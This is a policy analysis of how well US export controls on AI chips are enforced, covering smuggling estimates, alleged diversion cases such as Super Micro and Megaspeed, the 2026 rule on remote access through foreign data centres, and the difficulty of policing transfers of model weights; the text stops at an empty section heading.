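The United States has restricted the sale of AI chips to China since 2022, but hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have probably reached the country anyway. Chips should be easier to control than almost anything else in AI, and much easier than model weights, because they are physical objects with serial numbers and only a handful of companies make them. They are therefore the best available test of whether a control can work abroad.

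### How many chips got through

The most detailed recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than two.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. The first starts from 12 cases that prosecutors or journalists have described, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form:

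total smuggled = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The detection rate has the largest effect on the estimated total and is also the hardest to know. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, a detection rate of 80 per cent gives a total of about 190,000, and a rate of 10 per cent gives 1.5 million. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

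The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers can advertise. Journalists found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for annual sales per dealer. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The central estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

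| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The oldest of these estimates comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 Chinese listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although it called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Later estimates have replaced this figure, but they are not fully independent of it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, projected the CNAS estimate forward, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's dealer model.

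Researchers who count only documented transactions find far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in roughly the six months to January 2026. The group says these figures almost certainly understate the true volume. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes a Financial Times estimate that the trade reached $1 billion in just three months of 2025, based on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge.

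Almost 90 per cent of the alleged total in Epoch AI's list comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. No court has yet decided whether the allegations in either are true.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations but does not name the manufacturer.

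Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction and claimed to be the end user. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China this way in about three weeks in April and May 2025.

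The manufacturer audited the buyer's stock in August 2025. According to prosecutors, the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras allegedly filmed the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moving them onto the replicas.

The self-reporting step that failed was the buyer's statement about who would use the servers. The manufacturer's compliance staff filed that statement and also inspected the goods, but prosecutors say that two of their senior colleagues had helped produce the false documents. An inspector could have counted boxes and read stickers without noticing a problem, but trying to switch the servers on would have shown that they didn't work.

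The charges came ten months after the spring 2025 shipments. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on the manufacturer's shipments to the buyer long before the case became public, so officials had suspicions well before they could bring charges. Liaw is awaiting trial, and the Taiwan manager is a fugitive.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. C4ADS, citing press reports, describes it as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports. Its owners may have ties to China. If its ultimate parent were Chinese, suppliers would have needed a licence to send it advanced chips.

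Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 in the company's equipment. Epoch AI treated the difference of 50,000 as an allegation of diversion. The missing chips could have been in storage or on their way to another site, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the official timeline, to which prosecutors have since added charges:

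- 2024: Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity.
- May 2025: Its investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect the company's premises and interview its chief executive.
- After the inspection: The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation.
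- 8 December 2026: Prosecutors bring charges that mention Megaspeed.

The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes new charges in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors accuse Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, of conspiring with Liaw and the Taiwan manager. They allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China, and ordered them through his own companies to hide who they were for. They also allege that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that, according to the Justice Department, one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

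Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that Shao faces up to 30 years in prison on three conspiracy charges but is a fugitive. The indictment charges three individuals and does not charge Megaspeed. Prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part, and Scribner reports that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

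If the allegations are true, the controls again failed because the buyer misrepresented itself. A seller that screened the order would have checked the name of Shao's company, not Megaspeed's. Huang told a Senate committee that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). That description is fair, although Nvidia also has a commercial interest in giving it.

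The indictment also complicates the estimates. Epoch AI counted Super Micro and Megaspeed separately because press reports suggested that Megaspeed had other suppliers. The alleged total is too high if the same servers appear in both entries, but it may be too low if Shao's orders came on top of the 50,000 missing chips.

### Was the Commerce inquiry halted?

The claim that the government halted its Megaspeed inquiry comes from a New York Times report of 9 November 2026, which Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes at length. The Times reported that Commerce's work stopped suddenly in late 2025, after Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators for information and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. Some officials feared that this had tainted the case, and the Times's sources said the government moved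 it to the Justice Department to protect it. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relies on the same report, so it is not independent confirmation.

The departments issued the joint statement a week later, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting. They presented the transfer as a step that followed the June inspection and did not mention the email. In both accounts, the Justice Department took over, and its investigation continued, so "halted" is accurate at most for Commerce's own work.

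Other insiders have complained more broadly. One source said that chip-smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI.

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports insiders' claims that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies held back smuggling investigations. Nobody has tested these claims in court or under oath. If they are true, more inspectors would not have been enough to enforce the controls, because the inspectors' superiors would still have decided which cases went forward.

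### Smaller cases

By mid-November 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling, according to the joint statement. Few of the allegations have led to a conviction or an admission. The Hao Global case led to a plea deal, which Epoch AI cites as evidence that 1,776 H100s reached China.

Prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, to ship Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Fortune (2026) reports that 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, allegedly reached China this way between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, involving ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The weak step was the check on the customer, since a property company has no obvious use for hundreds of AI chips.

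Two other cases involve California companies:

- The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged plan to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a hardware company and send them to China through Thailand.
- In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The charges in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) concern servers that he allegedly smuggled to China.

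After a single arrest, investigators can sometimes trace earlier shipments through the smuggler's invoices and messages, which is one reason Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chips than for some other illegal trades. But this gives prosecutors evidence without getting the chips back, as with the 400 A100s, which had already gone.

### What the transit countries did

Singapore has cooperated with the United States without adopting its controls. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use the country to evade them. He also said that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia never entered Singapore, according to the Associated Press article *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Megaspeed had its offices and executives in Singapore but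 kept its machines elsewhere, so Singaporean customs officers would have had no chips to inspect.

After the joint inspection in June 2025, Singapore's authorities did not find enough evidence to charge Megaspeed's chief executive. They let her go and barred her from returning. They have also been investigating whether the company made false declarations when it bought servers, and whether servers sent to Malaysia later went elsewhere.

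Singapore had already charged three men with fraud in February 2025, for allegedly lying to server suppliers about the final customer. The matching entries in Epoch AI's list, under the names Li Ming and Aperia, cover about 15,600 H100s worth $390 million. That is far more chips than in most of the American cases. Singapore brought the charges under its own law and didn't need a chip control to do so.

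In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. The rule gives Malaysian officials grounds to stop a shipment, which a breach of American law alone would not. But officials still have to find smuggled chips themselves, since smugglers who repack servers in unmarked boxes are unlikely to give notice.

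Thailand, Vietnam and India appear in these cases mainly as places the chips passed through. A stricter rule in Malaysia may divert more of the trade to its neighbours without reducing the total. BIS's November 2026 rule, which added licence requirements for several of these countries, gives American officials another chance to review a sale before it happens.

### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

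Smuggling on this scale does not mean that the controls had no effect. They could still have left Chinese developers with fewer chips, at higher prices, than they would otherwise have had. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough calculation of how much computing power China had at the end of 2025:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | Smuggled share of that total | China's share of the world total |
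|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low) | 1.5 million | 19 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 660,000 (central) | 1.9 million | 35 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 1.6 million (high) | 2.8 million | 57 per cent | 13 per cent |

In the central case, smuggling increased China's stock by about half, but China still had less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Even in the high case, it had about an eighth.

Black-market prices suggest that Chinese companies wanted to buy more chips, so weak demand probably doesn't explain the low share. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One broker's chips cost about $50 million and sold for $103 million. Buyers would not pay that much extra if they could easily get the same chips legally.

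Chinese developers have also complained about the controls. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. Huang, who opposes the restrictions, has described China's $50 billion AI market as "effectively closed" to American companies. Both men had reasons to emphasise the harm, but they would have had little to complain about if smuggling had made the controls meaningless.

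However, by Epoch AI's central estimate, the computing power smuggled each year tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Its central estimate of the total is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. If one Chinese developer had all of it, a shortage of chips would not prevent it from training a very large model. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, concludes that smugglers are systematically circumventing the controls.

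How much the smuggled chips help depends on who has them. One dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 300 H100s would take more than 25 years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could run existing models for many users. The largest alleged schemes involved tens of thousands of chips.

Developers can also get more out of limited hardware. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with the first controls. Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI's totals don't include. Huang argues that, in the longer term, keeping American chips out of China protects Chinese chipmakers from competition and forces them to improve. If he is right, the controls could slow Chinese developers now but help them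 later.

The evidence that the controls reduced the amount of computing power in China is fairly strong, because the shortage shows up in both quantities and prices. The evidence on how the controls affected the quality of Chinese models is weaker. Nobody can observe how good the models would have been without the controls, and engineering skill, data and rented chips also affect quality.

These effects will now be harder to separate because the United States has loosened the controls. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. The Associated Press reports that the Commerce Department has approved sales of about 880,000 chips, including H200s. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so if all 880,000 were H200s and reached China, they would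 provide more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. However, the approved chips may not all be delivered, and China has itself restricted imports of some Nvidia chips.

### What carries over to model weights

Much of the deception in these cases would work just as well for model weights. A buyer can lie about who will use a model, a front company can sign the contract, and an employee of the developer can help with the paperwork. Investigators would have the same trouble gathering evidence from several countries, and suspects could be just as hard to arrest.

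Chips can be counted, so investigators had clues that they would not get from a copied model file, since copying leaves nothing missing. Journalists could compare Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's count, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly needed thousands of replicas to hide what was missing.

Nvidia could also stop supplying Megaspeed. Cutting off supply would matter much less to a customer who already had a model's weights. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some data centres abroad to use a tool that verifies where their chips are.

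Partial success also achieves much less for weights than for chips. When agents in the Florida case stopped a shipment of 50 H200s, China received 50 fewer chips. A control that stops half of all chip smuggling halves the number of smuggled chips that reach buyers. But if a security team stops nine attempts to copy a model and the tenth succeeds, the thief has the whole model and can make as many copies as they like.

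## Can data centres police who uses their computing power?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that would have needed a licence to buy certain chips could rent them in Malaysia instead of smuggling them into China, usually without anyone breaking American law. The data centre operator could import the chips openly. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

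A Wall Street Journal investigation found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). In May 2026, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to receive advanced chips. But data centres could keep using the chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

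### What the remote access rule requires

The new section 744.24 in the November 2026 rule restricts remote access indirectly, by controlling the chips. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer them when the person doing so has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without fully reversing it.

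Before a sale, the server maker has to consider who will use the data centre. The operator then has to do the same whenever it takes on a customer or expands a contract, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer.

Several details determine how far the rule extends:

- **Linked sites:** Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
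- **Ultimate parents:** The test is where the parent has its headquarters, which may differ from where it is registered. Alibaba, for example, is a Cayman Islands company with headquarters in Hangzhou. BIS also expects operators to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, so they have to ask about minority shareholders too.
- **No de minimis relief:** The exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply.
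- **Recommender systems:** No licence is necessary for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, but its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China that want to receive the chips themselves. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary may therefore have a better chance of renting a thousand chips than of buying them.

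The rule's other main part requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. American-owned companies are exempt if the supplier meets the reporting conditions. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. The exemption does not cover section 744.24. An American cloud company could import chips into Johor without the new country licence, but would still need a licence under that section if it planned to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

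BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, lower their status under US export controls or require licences for more chip sales. It may also put the companies and people involved on the Entity List, or temporarily forbid exports to them. To use these threats fairly, BIS will have to distinguish a government that ignores evasion from one that has failed to find it.

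### How large is 12 million TPP?

The threshold is low relative to the size of data centres. With cooling, 758 H100s draw roughly one megawatt. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, or about 200 megawatts each on average, according to figures from its trade minister reported in Mustaffa (2026), *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Many of them do little AI work, however. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so five of the company's 72-chip racks would exceed it. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

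The threshold looks higher given what a customer could do with the chips. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model. A customer with 757 equally fast chips, one below the threshold, could do that much work in about five months.

TPP also measures speed, so a customer can make up for having fewer chips by using them for longer. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about four times as much computation as one that rents 2,000 for a month, but only the 2,000-chip order exceeds the threshold.

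Customers can also split their orders. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, none of them supplies enough to need a licence. This would work well for running finished models, since any site can answer any request. It is less useful for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and slow connections between sites leave them idle. The provision on linked sites therefore covers the kind of split that would help a developer most.

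### An operator with two sites

Consider a Malaysian operator with 4,000 H100s at two sites in Johor. A fast fibre connection joins the sites, and the operator runs them as one cloud. Three of its tenants need attention:

- A research company registered in Singapore uses 500 chips at the first site and 300 at the second. A holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns it, and a company with headquarters in Beijing owns the holding company.
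- A Chinese online retailer uses 1,000 chips to recommend products.
- A reseller rents 600 chips and lets its own customers use them by the hour.

The research company uses about 7.9 million TPP at the first site and 4.7 million at the second. Neither figure exceeds the threshold, but because the sites are linked, the threshold applies to their total of 12.6 million, and the operator needs a licence. The operator could avoid needing one by limiting the company to 750 chips, or by separating the sites so that they no longer work as one system.

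| What the operator must find out | Where it can look | What BIS could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the sites are linked | Its own network plans | An engineer on site could trace the connections |
| How much computing power the research company uses | Contracts, invoices and usage logs | The same records, if the operator hands them over |
| Who ultimately owns the research company | Singapore's company register for the first owner, then the tenant itself | The tenant's answer, checked against intelligence and foreign records |
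| Whether the retailer's chips only recommend products | The retailer's statement, power use and network traffic | Little more than the operator can |
| Who the reseller's customers are | The reseller's records | The same records, held by another foreign company |

Ownership is the easiest fact for the tenant to hide. The British Virgin Islands does not publish companies' shareholders, so the operator has to ask the tenant. If the tenant supplies a false ownership chart, the operator may not know that the parent is Chinese. But unlike a chip seller, an operator deals with its tenant for months, and may notice that most of the staff log in from Beijing or that the tenant pays its bills from a Chinese bank account. The EAR define "knowledge" broadly, so ignoring such signs would be risky. A careful tenant could conceal them by routing its connections through Singapore and paying from an account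 there.

The recommender exception is also hard to police, because a retailer could use the same chips to recommend products during the day and train a language model at night. The data centre operator can see how heavily the chips are used, but it usually can't see what they are computing without access to the customer's data.

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese-owned customer separately or to all of them combined. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power supplied to "companies" and in another to "an entity". Suppose the operator has cut the research company to 750 chips, and the reseller then rents 50 to a start-up in Shenzhen. Neither Chinese-owned customer exceeds the threshold alone, but if BIS adds their chips together, the total of 800 puts the operator over the limit. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the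 method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

### A few large operators, or every data centre?

Some companies that don't need a licence still have to check whether they do. An operator with only a handful of Chinese-owned tenants may never come near 12 million TPP, but to be sure, it has to know who owns its tenants and how much computing power each one uses. Operators in Frankfurt or São Paulo have to check too, because section 744.24 applies to data centres anywhere abroad that hold covered chips.

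Large operators are good targets for enforcement because they have fixed buildings, detailed usage records and a continuing need for chips. Customers near the threshold are too big to go unnoticed. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each H100, renting 758 of them costs about $13 million a year, so the operator can afford to investigate the buyer. But that revenue also gives the operator a reason to accept weak answers from the buyer, unless it believes that BIS might cut off its next delivery of chips.

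BIS could visit data centres more easily than it could check every tenant. At the pace of its quick inspections elsewhere, two agents could visit Malaysia's 117 data centres in about a month. Such visits might confirm that the chips were still there. Tracing owners through contracts and comparing usage logs with invoices would take far longer, and the agents would need cooperation from the operators and the Malaysian government.

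Malaysia has shown some willingness to help. On 24 November, the United States added Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its trade blacklist. Mustaffa reports that the Malaysian trade ministry then had an investment agency tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven. Operators can follow that instruction by checking customers' names, but to comply with section 744.24 they also have to look for Chinese parent companies that are on no list.

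The rule reduces the number of companies that BIS most needs to inspect, but requires more companies to investigate their own customers. BIS will benefit only if it can tell which operators have large Chinese tenants. Some operators will identify themselves by applying for licences. To find the rest, BIS could start with Nvidia's sales records and ask the largest buyers for lists of their tenants.

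Outside assessments of whether BIS can do this are limited. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries and did not show how much diversion new licences would prevent, compared with better enforcement of existing rules. That criticism is fair, although publishing the evidence might show smugglers what BIS knows.

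The rule's origin is also unusual. According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This does not make the rule unworkable, but BIS's staff will have to interpret terms that other officials chose.

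### The cost to the industry

The rule affected business before BIS had penalised anyone under it. Nvidia told local partners of a temporary suspension of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by early December. Banks had also put related loans on hold.

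Malaysia has much to lose because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. A Johor property consultant told Mustaffa that projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen". Industry sources expected less harm to operators with established customers and a broader range of services. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) reports that experts are concerned about damage to the region's reputation.

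These reactions are evidence that companies take the threat of losing supply seriously. They are weaker evidence about the effect of section 744.24, because the new country licences began on the same day and the Megaspeed listing followed within a week. A supplier that stops all shipments to Malaysia makes evasion harder, but it also cuts off lawful customers, such as hospitals and banks that have no Chinese owners.

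SemiAnalysis's Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) support some restrictions but argue in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that badly designed ones damage American interests. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the firm also expects Chinese developers to adapt by training models in China and running them on chips abroad. If they do, the controls would still make training harder. But running models is easier to divide among operators than training is, so BIS would have more small contracts to find.

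Operators that served Chinese companies before 19 November must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027. The official review alone can take 90 days, so an operator that spent December tracing its tenants' owners could submit a complete application and still miss the deadline. The public can comment until 19 January, less than a month before the deadline, so operators may have to act before BIS answers questions about how to count.

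### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster says that, in the rule, BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data-centre projects that served Chinese companies. If those projects were lawful, an operator with years of such contracts needs a licence only to continue them, but if some were already violations, it could face penalties for work it has finished.

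Operators have a good argument that they were acting within the rules. BIS had twice said that the regulations did not cover cloud computing, and its May 2026 guidance let existing data centres keep running. Parekh calls the Malaysian route "legal by design" and argues that the US government had chosen most of what the Wall Street Journal described.

That argument does not protect every contract. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider could require a licence if the supplier knew the provider would use them to train a model for a Chinese company with a military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purpose. An operator that lied about who would use its chips when it bought them would also have trouble relying on BIS's old opinions. The case that a rental was lawful looks strong if the tenant is an ordinary commercial customer and the operator bought the chips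 honestly, but no court has decided this yet.

### The Remote Access Security Act and identity checks

Congress may strengthen the control's legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export control law so that BIS could regulate remote access without having to identify an export or transfer of the chip. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). It had not become law by 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it as pending legislation. Lawmakers were also trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

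The act could also close a gap inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies only when there is an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. None of these happens when an American company buys chips for a data centre in Virginia. The rule therefore appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents those chips, although it would if they were in Johor. The new legal power would not help BIS identify the customer in either place.

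Checking cloud customers' identities could help data centres police who uses their computing power, but no general requirement to do so appears to be in force. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained certain powerful models. The department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed a year later, and President Trump then revoked the executive order that the reporting requirement was based on.

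Some rules require narrower checks. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026) notes that companies seeking case-by-case review of sales of chips such as the H200 to China must certify that they have customer checks and safeguards on remote access. Operators covered by section 744.24 must also investigate their customers, but they can decide how to do it.

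An operator can establish who signed a contract from a passport and a company certificate. It also needs ownership records to find the customer's ultimate parent company, and a running total of each customer's use to apply the threshold. Large operators already collect the usage figures for billing. Resellers are the weak point, because a reseller could divide a thousand chips among 20 accounts that all have valid documents but are controlled by a single company in Beijing.

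## Why is a transfer of model weights hard to police?

A developer whose model weights have reached the wrong company cannot cut off that company's access to them. A data centre that discovers it has been renting chips to a disguised Chinese customer, by contrast, can cut off the customer's computing power by closing the account. In January 2025, BIS justified its control on weights partly by warning that a thief could send copies "anywhere in the world instantaneously".

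The same features that made model weights seem worth controlling also make the controls hard to enforce. They affect all four tests of enforceability: detection, proof, access to the offender and the size of the penalty.

### Nothing goes missing

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so it creates no gap like the one in Megaspeed's chip count. Counting the copies would not help much either, because developers make so many themselves. A model with one trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. Running it requires the memory of at least 25 H100s, which in practice means four eight-chip servers. A developer serving customers with 20,000 H100s could therefore be running 625 copies in several cities. It would add and delete copies as demand changed during the day, so an auditor who found one extra would have no reason to suspect theft.

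Detection depends mainly on the developer's own security staff, who may notice an unusual transfer in their logs. An informant or intelligence agency might also learn of it, perhaps months later.

An investigator who finds an exact copy of the weights abroad can easily identify it by comparing a digital fingerprint, calculated from the file's contents, with the original's. But the fingerprint does not show how the file got there. A chip can be traced to an invoice by its serial number, but identical copies of a file cannot be traced this way unless the developer has marked each recipient's copy differently. If 200 employees and six business partners had access, any of them could be the source.

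It may not even be clear who exported the file. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* quotes the EAR's definition of an exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item abroad. A developer that sends weights to its foreign subsidiary fits that definition, but one whose weights are taken by a foreign hacker does not, since nobody in the United States decided to send them. The hacker has broken American law but is probably beyond its reach.

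Just Security also argues that a developer could be liable if a user tricks its model into revealing controlled information, because civil penalties do not depend on intent. If BIS took the same view of stolen weights, developers would have a stronger reason to guard them, but also a reason not to report a theft.

### No customs post

The time needed to send a model is easy to calculate:

time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ connection speed

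For one trillion weights at 16 bits each, a connection of one gigabit per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Storing the weights less precisely makes the file smaller and the transfer quicker, usually with some loss of accuracy:

| Bits per weight | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
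| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |

Many offices have a one-gigabit connection, but a data-centre link of 100 gigabits per second can carry more than 1,000 terabytes a day. A two-terabyte set of model weights would use about 0.2 per cent of that capacity. Companies routinely send backups, datasets and video of this size between countries, usually encrypted, so someone monitoring the connection could not tell model weights from a film archive.

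The government also has no export declaration to check when weights are sent electronically, because American trade regulations exempt electronic transmissions from the declarations that chip sellers file. GlobalFoundries' declarations were inaccurate, but they at least recorded that 74 shipments had taken place.

Without a border check, authorities also lose the chance to intervene. In the Florida chip case, law enforcement stopped two shipments before they reached China, but a transfer of weights can start and finish overnight. A later investigation can lead to punishment, but it cannot recover every copy.

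### The number that decides control is not in the file

Suppose police in another country seize a drive containing a model with one trillion weights and need to know whether the January 2025 rule covered it. By the engineers' rule of six, training the model on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, while 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 and exceed it. Either way, the file would be the same size and could have the same internal structure.

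The second model would probably score better on tests, but scores also depend on the quality of the data and the training methods.

Counting all of a model's weights can also overstate how much computation its training took. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. An examiner who applied the rule of six to all the weights would get about 6 × 10^25 operations, while the correct calculation gives about 3.3 × 10^24, one-eighteenth as many. An expert could learn from the file how many weights the model uses for each token, but the number of training tokens is public only because DeepSeek published it.

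Prosecutors would therefore need the developer's training records. Chip purchases and cloud invoices could help to clear a small company, since 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak would take about eight years to reach the threshold. But prosecutors could not use them to show that a large company, such as the French one with 30,000 chips, had crossed it.

Even complete records might not settle whether a model needed a licence. The control-list entry did not say how to count a run that a developer had abandoned halfway and restarted from an earlier version. For a model close to the threshold, the answer could depend on whether an engineer counted the wasted work.

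### Altered copies

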